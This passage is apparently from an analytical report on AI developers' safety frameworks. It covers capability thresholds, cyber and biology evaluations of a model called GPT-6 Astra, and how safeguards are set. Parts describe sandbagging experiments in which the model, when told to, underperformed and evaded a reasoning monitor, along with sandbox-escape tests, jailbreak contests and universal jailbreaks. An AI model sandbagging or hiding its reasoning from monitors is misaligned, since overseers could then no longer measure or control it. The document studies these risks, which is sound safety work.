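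OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a different speed test, which is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, or about four weeks. A lasting doubling of the pace would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed test. Google's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a doubling is enough.

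### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and each new generation of models raises the figure by 4 percentage points. A developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 10 points. If it compares each model with the previous one, no model will ever reach the threshold, even when most novices can complete the task. If it compares every model with the 5 percent baseline, the third generation exceeds the threshold, at 17 percent.

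Jackson and colleagues argue that developers who compare new models with earlier AI systems may treat growing potential for harm as acceptable progress and gradually come to accept intolerable risks. They would rather compare models with people or with tools that do not use AI. They direct this criticism at most frameworks, but it fits some thresholds much better than others. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Google's baseline for all kinds of misuse is a world without generative AI, so neither baseline changes when a rival releases a stronger model. Amazon's baseline does change if its "publicly available research or tools" include other companies' chatbots.

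Meta's framework uses two baselines. It includes a catastrophe only if nobody could cause it in the same way without "general-purpose AI", but its cyber scenarios compare costs with what is feasible without "Frontier AI". A model from two years ago is general-purpose but may no longer be at the frontier, so someone could count its help as part of the baseline in a cyber scenario. That baseline would then rise over time.

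For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline. Choosing 2023 rather than 2021 probably makes little difference, because the models of 2023 could not replace a world-leading specialist. The choice could matter more for novices, who might have learned something useful from those models, but Anthropic states no baseline for its known-weapons threshold.

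A fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time. Nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021, and today's search engines return AI-written answers along with links. An internet-only group with AI tools switched off, like the one in the trial with novices in a laboratory, is a workable substitute, but its members may have picked up knowledge or habits from AI before the trial began.

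Once models generally exceed a fixed threshold, it also stops distinguishing between them, because every new release exceeds it, even a weak model that adds nothing to what the public already has. Comparing a model with its current rivals is useful at that point. Google uses both a fixed baseline and this comparison. It defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, then considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. This division is reasonable, provided the comparison with rivals never affects whether a model has crossed the threshold.

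### When a number drifts away from the harm

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative but found few numbers in the existing ones. Magic uses a tenfold cut in cost, and one of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. The 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

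The speedup a model gives its user is easy to score, but it could be high for a fairly harmless model and undefined for a dangerous one. A model might double a professional's productivity by speeding up routine work that had never limited how much damage the professional could do. Another might enable an amateur to carry out an attack for the first time, so there would be no unaided time to compare with.

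A threshold tied to a particular test has a similar weakness. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 95 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, Astra would have crossed the threshold with its reported score of 100 percent. But OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen some of the test's material in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Even an uncontaminated score would measure a model's ability to exploit known flaws, whereas the danger lies mainly in unknown ones.

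Developers can also train a model to score higher or lower on a particular test. If a single test determined whether a model needed expensive safeguards, a company could remove the topics it covers from the training data without reducing related dangers.

Meta ties its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes but has no fixed set of tests for them. It picks tests to suit each model's abilities and the latest research, because the science of evaluating models is still young and new tests appear as capabilities develop. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that this is a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

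A compromise is to define the threshold in terms of the harm and attach indicators that the developer can replace. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, changing the test but keeping the threshold. It calls such tests "proxies" and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier.

This works only if the developer can't replace an indicator merely because a model has triggered it. When a model triggers one of Google's alert thresholds, the company may move that alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the actual capability threshold. Sometimes that will be correct, because early-warning tests do become too easy. But a company under pressure to release a model could move the alert threshold every time. It would be safer to choose the replacement test before seeing how the new model scores on it, publish the results of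 both the old and new tests, and treat the capability threshold as crossed if no valid indicator remains.

A threshold defined by harm can also be too hard to test. "Additional expected harm at severe scale" describes the harm almost directly, but a tester would need a complete risk model to apply it. The definition needs to include an observable ability and the reasoning that connects it to the harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons does this fairly well, because a biologist could at least say what one of the specialists it mentions contributes and look for that in a model.

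### Rewriting Google's cyber threshold

Google's cyber threshold is a good one to rewrite because it specifies little beyond the harm and the baseline. All the figures in the new version are invented.

| Part | Google's wording | Measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None | One person with a computing degree who has never broken into a network |
| Task | "High impact cyber attacks" | Enter a copy of a mid-sized company's network, defended to a named standard with staff on watch, and copy out marked files |
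| Baseline | No generative AI | The same person without generative AI, who succeeds in 2 percent of attempts |
| Amount of uplift | "Sufficient" | A rise from 2 percent to at least 11 percent |
| Reliability | None | The share of first attempts that succeed; an attempt ends if the defenders remove the intruder |
| Autonomy | None | The person may guide the model at any point |
| Tools and budget | None | Standard hacking software, 20 working days, $10,000 of computing, and the model's safeguards switched off |
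| Harm | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | $1 billion a year in added expected losses |

The 11 percent is the success rate at which the model adds $1 billion a year in expected losses. Suppose that without AI such people make 500 serious attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is then $100 million a year. If the model draws in more attackers and attempts rise to 1,000, an 11 percent success rate raises the expected loss to $1.1 billion, which is $1 billion more than without AI.

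A developer could test this with 60 volunteers and treat the model as below the threshold only if no more than two of them succeeded. If the true success rate were 11 percent, the model would pass by chance about 3 percent of the time. If the model gave no help, it would still fail about 12 percent of the time, and the developer would have to add safeguards or run a larger trial. The trial would take about five person-years of work, so the developer would want indicators that take less work to screen out weak models first. Real criminals may have longer than 20 days, which is a reason to add a safety margin.

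Ruth and Daniel could still disagree about this threshold, but only about something they could look up or estimate. If Daniel expected 2,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, he could calculate that the threshold should be 5.5 percent. He could also show that the trial would then be too small, because a model exactly at the new threshold would pass it about a third of the time.

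## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A trial with 60 volunteers, like the one for the rewritten cyber threshold, takes about five person-years of work, so a developer can't run one on every version of every model. It needs quicker tests, called indicators, to pick out the models that need a full trial. The developer should set a cut-off score for each indicator before it sees a new model's results. Otherwise someone who wants to release the model will usually find a reason why its score isn't alarming.

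### From cheap tests to expensive ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, starts with inexpensive tests. The developer picks public sets of questions and coding problems and sets a cut-off for each, well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. One suggested test is a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57 percent. A cautious developer might choose a cut-off of 45 percent. A model that stays below every cut-off needs no further tests for now, provided the developer hasn't trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If the model reaches any cut-off, the developer must run a full evaluation.

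The full evaluation relies on rule-out tests, which use tasks that a dangerous model could almost certainly do. For example, a model that can't explain on paper why an experiment failed probably can't coach a novice through one. If it can explain the failure, it might still be a poor coach, so the developer then needs a more realistic test. METR's examples include giving non-experts safe laboratory tasks and comparing how they do with and without the model.

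Developers can sometimes skip a test by comparing a model with one they have already examined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example in its appendix on GPT-6 Luna, a less capable model of the same generation. Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level in biology, so OpenAI did not run the harder tests for the Critical level. Skipping them is sensible as long as the easier tests rank the two models correctly.

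### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own tests.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. METR wants developers to try as hard at this as a malicious person who had stolen the model's weights and code. That could include training the model further on harmful tasks, connecting it to useful software and having several copies work together. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a criminal may need only one success.

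Safety training can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. On a 60-question test about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's cut-off of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between those two scores, so the test doesn't show whether it is above the cut-off. For the most sensitive tests, OpenAI also uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are meant to answer questions that a safety-trained model might refuse.

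More worryingly, a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

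Astra was following instructions in those experiments, so they don't show that it underperforms on its own. But treating a low score as evidence of low capability now means assuming that the model was trying. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, and OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also scored slightly lower on biology tests for the High level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility of sandbagging when discussing those tests, though he is more worried about sandbagging in general than about these scores.

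High scores can mislead too, mainly when a model has already seen the answers. In one task on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known flaws, OpenAI gave Astra a browser flaw to exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. This showed less about Astra's ability to work out something new than the score suggested.

Sandbagging therefore casts much more doubt on some of OpenAI's conclusions about Astra than on others. A working attack on a browser is evidence of capability even if Astra was sandbagging, but OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology could be wrong if Astra hid what it can do.

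### How large a safety margin should be

Even an honest, well-prepared model will score differently from one set of tasks to another. If its true success rate is p and it attempts n independent tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is:

- √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A measured success rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate. Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets (45 percent) on Sandbox Bench, a test of attacks on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its models. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent. With 869 tasks, the uncertainty would be only about 3 percentage points either way.

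Small tests are especially poor at ruling out a capability. If a model fails all of n tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This rule of thumb overstates the limit when n is small. For seven failures in seven tasks, it gives about 43 percent, while the exact limit is 35 percent.

How sure a developer has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. The developer should act when:

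- P × M > (1 − P) × F, or equivalently P > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 5 percent. This would be the right policy even though the models it acted on would usually turn out to be safe.

The model will also keep improving between tests and while the developer prepares safeguards. A reasonable safety margin is therefore:

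- progress per month × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) + measurement error

Suppose scores on an indicator rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every six months, safeguards take two months to prepare, and the measurement could be off by 5 points. The margin is 3 points for each of the eight months, plus 5 for measurement error, or 29 points. If a score of 80 would indicate real danger, the developer should act at 51. With monthly tests, it could wait until 66.

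The calculation assumes steady progress. On Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat 1 of 22 targets, and its next, Astra, beat 10. That increase of 41 percentage points exceeds a margin of 29. Developers therefore need to test during training as well as between releases. METR's template requires a new evaluation whenever a model has four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. It also requires one at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable.

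### Early-warning levels

METR proposes that developers publish two scores for each dangerous capability. The lower score is an early-warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model does not have the capability. The higher score is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer should spend money on expert tests.

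Under the template, the developer would also have to make a safety case before training a leading model further, arguing that the next step will not take the model past any threshold for which the safeguards aren't ready. An outside organisation would have to approve the safety case.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed a way to give even earlier warning. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies stop using loosely defined capability thresholds and instead watch for "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a dangerous capability requires. A company would commit to protective measures when a model acquired certain of these skills, and would pause development or deployment if it could not then make a convincing safety case. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of skills for each danger, so that outsiders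 could check every company against the same list.

Pistillo considers the objections that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list, and that it would be out of date by the time everyone agreed on it. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He replies that companies could start with what they already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and let the formal standard follow.

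Precursory capabilities help more with the problem of speed than with the problem of knowledge. A missing skill rules out danger only if the model has no way around it, and testers can easily be wrong about that. On ExploitBench, a tester who had listed "can exploit this particular flaw" as a necessary step would have been reassured when Astra failed at it, moments before Astra broke in by another route. Precursory capabilities are therefore more useful as additional warning signs than as a replacement for the thresholds.

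### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It cited expert judgement and internal tests from the previous few days, but published no scores. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. Astra was still in development, so OpenAI had time to gather stronger evidence before release.

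By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. ExploitBench was no longer much help, since Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. On the newer version of the benchmark, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities, OpenAI put Astra's best success rate at 31.5 percent.

The most important evidence came from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's own experts ran Astra against real, widely used software. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a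 separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The same day, it published the system card, which includes results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and longer simulated operations.

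| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in the part of a browser that runs web code | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software that isolates a model | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, by Irregular | Attack real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
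| CyScenarioBench, by Irregular | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Evasion tasks, by Irregular | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra had become much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category, "Elite". This is weak evidence of a limit on their abilities, because there were only seven challenges and the difficulty labels did not predict success well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges and 17 percent of the Hard ones, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

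The strongest outside evidence on end-to-end attacks came three months after the release, when the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had not deliberately built a way into the network, and it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

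GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78 percent in that setting, at 95 percent confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was on watch, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Astra had improved little at avoiding detection, so the result might have been different on a network with alert defenders.

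### Which words the evidence settled

A model can meet OpenAI's definition either by attacking hardened systems through unknown flaws or by carrying out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI's case in September relied on the first of these. Both OpenAI and Irregular watched Astra find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, so there is little doubt that it can.

Whether Astra worked "without human intervention" is nearly settled. The experts intervened once, when they noticed that the browser lacked some protections and sent Astra back to work. They gave it no technical help, and Astra did all the remaining work itself. A strict reader could still object, since in a real attack somebody would have to notice the missing protections.

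Whether Astra can defeat "hardened" targets is still in dispute. OpenAI's experts saw it defeat the public version of a browser. Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target, and one of Astra's browser attacks in its tests worked only because the tester had turned off a layer of protection. Both results can be correct if the two organisations used different targets or let Astra work for different lengths of time. Because a failed test gives only a lower bound on Astra's capability, OpenAI's success should count for more.

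The evidence did not settle whether the attacks covered "many" systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI had two targets, which it did not name because some copies may still be vulnerable, and Irregular added successful attacks on mobile phones and databases. These widen the range but don't show how many systems are enough. The definition also requires attacks "of all severity levels", and OpenAI gave no breakdown by severity.

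OpenAI's decision was a reasonable judgement, but an outsider could not have worked it out from the scores. The company publishes a cut-off for each of its biology tests but describes none that decided the cyber question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reflects this difference in its headings, which list biology tests "used to assess" a capability level but cyber tests "used to inform the assessment" of one.

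After OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, it could compare other models with it. On 22 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity. Sol's best score on the recently disclosed flaws was 5.5 percent, compared with Astra's 31.5 percent, and Luna solved none of them.

Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released after rating it High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of that level in September, when it solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research.

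### Biology, where nobody can test the harm

Nobody can ethically ask a novice to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so developers use substitute tests. The argument connecting those tests to the real harm then becomes the weakest part of the decision. Testing is more direct for cyberattacks, since a tester can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and then report the flaw to the browser's maker.

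For the High level, OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests whether a model can solve laboratory problems as well as experts can. It set three of the four cut-offs at about the level that only the top fifth of experts reach, and the fourth at the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
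|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs after the adjustment for refusals, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI suspects two of these tests are now too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

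OpenAI's tests for the Critical level are even less closely linked to the harm. They use harmless stand-ins, such as predicting how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Three of the four cut-offs are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI says the cut-offs are difficult to set. Astra scored below all four. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further experimental tests in the November system card. One uses 21 unpublished results from academic laboratories to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support.

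Uplift trials assess the danger more directly because they measure what people can do with a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic estimated from its threat model that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, while an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much.

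The result was below both cut-offs, but not by a reliable margin. The margin of error was about 13 percentage points for each group, and if the internet group's true average had been 20 percent, the ratio would have been above three. A multiple is also a poor cut-off when the baseline is high. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the improvement would have been only fourfold, and no model could have reached the upper cut-off of five. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 anyway, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

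Someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon, so Active Site's trial tested novices in a real laboratory. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by up to about 9 percentage points or raising it by up to about 6. This is fairly good evidence against an uplift of 10 points, but not against one of 5.

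The trial did find hints of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A larger trial could narrow that range. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the share who finish everything.

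### Acting when nobody can rule it out

The best evidence can take months to collect, so a developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot rule out a capability acts as though the model has it. The developer applies the required protections, or stops development and deployment until it can apply them. OpenAI followed this practice with Astra in August 2026, as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

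The practice makes sense whenever a missed crossing would do far more harm than a false alarm, but false alarms still do some harm. OpenAI delayed Astra and warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or block legitimate work, including network defense. It also initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, some defenders would have needlessly gone without a useful tool.

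Applying safeguards because a capability cannot be ruled out can also discourage testing. A company may keep cheap safeguards in place indefinitely and never find out whether they are necessary, while one facing expensive safeguards has a reason to lower its standard for ruling the capability out. Developers could guard against both problems by stating in advance which result would rule the capability out and when they expect to have it. OpenAI took 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite finding on Astra, which was quick enough for the interim judgment to have been useful.

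OpenAI has applied the practice less strictly in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, it acted on preliminary results because they did not rule out the Critical level. In biology, it concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards because the model scored below cut-offs that OpenAI considers preliminary, on tests that give only a lower bound on capability. That conclusion may well be correct, but the scores do not rule out the Critical level.

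## Setting targets for safeguards and for the evidence that they work

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule this out, it has to work out how strong the safeguards must be. It can use the same threat model it used to set the threshold to estimate how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

### Pairing a capability with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose that developers set thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, for instance by its score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by how many conversations a month get past them. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own, and the developer chooses both thresholds to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. In an invented example, a developer whose model solves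 60 percent of Cybench must protect the weights to a specified security level, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

The extortion example shows how to calculate the second half of a pair. Without the model, gangs cause $100 million of damage a year, and the developer will tolerate another $100 million. Suppose tests suggest that gangs using the model would make 300 attempts a year and succeed in 4 percent of them, at $50 million each:

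- harm with the model = 300 × 0.04 × $50 million = $600 million
- added harm = $600 million − $100 million = $500 million
- share the safeguards must remove = ($500 million − $100 million) / $500 million = 80 percent

If A is the added harm without safeguards and T is the tolerance, the safeguards must remove a share of at least 1 − T/A. The target rises with the model's ability:

| Success rate with the model | Added harm without safeguards | Reduction needed | Reduction needed if half the tolerance is kept as a margin |
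|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33% | $100 million | None | 50% |
| 2% | $200 million | 50% | 75% |
| 4% | $500 million | 80% | 90% |
| 8% | $1.1 billion | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | $2.9 billion | 97% | 98% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the best available safeguards would remove only half of the added harm, the developer can't release a model that raises the success rate above 2 percent. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. A developer that can't reach the control threshold should pause development until it can.

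In November, Anthropic took the milder step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing release protects against misuse by the public, but not against theft or against a misaligned model inside the company.

### Outcomes and lists of measures

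Campos and colleagues want developers to decide how much protection they need before deciding how to provide it. "Remove 80 percent of the added harm" is a mitigation objective because it states the amount of protection. A list of measures such as "train the model to refuse, filter its answers and ban abusers" does not, since a developer could do all three badly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets required outcomes for misuse but mostly lists good practices for preventing theft of model weights. For misuse, the company must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: users can't get the dangerous help, monitors will stop them before the harm grows too large, or only trustworthy people have access. The practices for preventing theft include encryption, strong authentication, outside audits and security staff on call at all hours. The list doesn't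 specify which attackers a company has to stop, so a company could do everything on it and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

In its current policy, Anthropic states its recommendations for the industry as outcomes to achieve, but describes much of its own plan as measures to take. For known weapons, the company promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI systems that screen requests and answers. This ties the minimum to an old product, and the extortion table shows that filters of constant strength let through more harm as models improve.

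Lists of safeguards have advantages. An auditor can check fairly quickly whether a company encrypts its weights, while judging whether a spy could steal them takes skill and argument. Engineers also need to know what to build, and they can see that from a list. A sensible framework would use the outcome as the standard and treat the list as the current plan for meeting it, to be changed when it stops working.

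### Matching the objective to the actor

How strong a safeguard has to be depends on whom it must stop. Filters that stop a biology graduate working alone may only delay a team with millions of dollars.

| Threat | Actor | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | OpenAI's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for known weapons | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training | They do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Cover every plausible known route to severe harm before release |
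| Misuse for novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Even such a team is unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
| Theft of weights | Opportunistic thieves at first, and states as capability grows | Precautions against opportunistic theft for known weapons; roughly RAND's SL4 for novel weapons and automated research | A list of security practices at High; nothing specified at Critical |
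| Misalignment | The model itself | The model does not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Cover every plausible known route with claims such as reliable oversight or an inability to act alone |

"SL4" comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Each of its five security levels corresponds to the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop:

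| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The same groups' top-priority operations |

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet SL4, but it commits only to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Anthropic says its ASL-3 security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state since May 2025.

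Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets the company has met or dropped, describes prototypes of systems cut off from outside networks for stronger security. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

For automated research, Anthropic also recommends protection against employees, including the chief executive. Employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, so training the public model to refuse requests won't stop them. The company needs to divide up access and monitor how people use it.

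The misalignment objective is the hardest to verify. OpenAI suggests that testers train a model to misbehave as much as possible, or play the part of such a model themselves, and then see whether the monitors catch the misbehavior. This is a good test because it doesn't require knowing the real model's goals, but the testers may be less inventive than a future model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, a model that is High only in self-improvement needs only security controls.

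### Why a refusal rate is not enough

OpenAI reported in its September announcement that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The improvement is large, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent.

An attacker who fails can try again. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 26 for a 90 percent chance of getting one answer from Astra, up from about five with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sending 26 messages might take an afternoon. A group that needed 20 separate answers would have to make about 235 attempts on average, which would give the company's monitors many chances to notice. The same refusal rate can therefore provide a lot of protection or almost none, depending on how much help the attack requires and what happens after a refusal.

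A low jailbreak rate can be just as misleading. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Only four teams got through all eight levels, so the failure rate per chat was tiny. But one of those teams used a universal jailbreak, a single trick that worked at every level. If someone published such a trick, people with no skill could copy it.

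The share of attackers who get through can also differ from the share of harm that remains. In the extortion example, if all gangs were equally dangerous, the developer would meet its target by keeping useful help from 80 percent of them. But if the 20 percent that got through were the most skilled and would have caused half of the added damage, the safeguards would prevent only the other half.

### From red-teamers' effort to an estimate of risk

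*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The developer first asks red-teamers, people who attack its defences at its request, to try to evade the safeguards, and estimates how much effort this takes. It then puts that estimate into an uplift model, which predicts how far the extra difficulty would discourage misuse. It repeats the estimate after release so that it can respond quickly if evasion becomes easier. The developer uses the estimates, the model and this monitoring to argue that the risk is low.

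OpenAI's framework includes a similar idea. One of its suggested tests for safeguards is how often red-teamers succeed for a given amount of resources.

Applied to the extortion gangs, again with invented figures, the method might look like this:

| Cost of getting past the safeguards | Share of gangs that would pay it and succeed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 95% | $475 million |
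| $5,000 | 50% | $250 million |
| $20,000 | 30% | $150 million |
| $60,000 | 15% | $75 million |

The developer could now set a target of making evasion cost a gang at least $60,000. That would leave $75 million of added harm, $25 million below the tolerance.

The developer might need the remaining $25 million for emergencies. If someone published a jailbreak that anyone could use for $100, harm would accumulate at a rate of $475 million a year until the developer fixed it, so the $25 million would cover about three weeks a year with such a jailbreak in circulation. If the developer set aside the $25 million for theft of the weights instead, the yearly chance of theft would have to stay below about 6 percent, because public weights would raise the added harm to the full $500 million. Nobody can patch stolen weights, so if they stayed useful to criminals for three years, the limit would be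 about 2 percent. The developer can therefore use one risk tolerance to set targets for the strength of the filters, the speed of repairs and the security of the weights, but it has to divide the $25 million between the last two.

The second column is the weakest part of the table. Nobody has reliable data on how many criminals would give up at a given price, and Clymer and colleagues' approach depends on such an estimate. The price can also fall without any change in the safeguards. A gang that spent $60,000 on a jailbreak could sell it to 20 others for $3,000 each, and according to the table, more than half of all gangs would pay that. The developer should therefore track the cheapest way to obtain a jailbreak as well as the cost of finding one. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, which could provide some of this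 information.

### How much proof is enough

Besides a mitigation objective, the developer needs an assurance target that specifies what evidence to produce, who must be convinced and how sure they must be.

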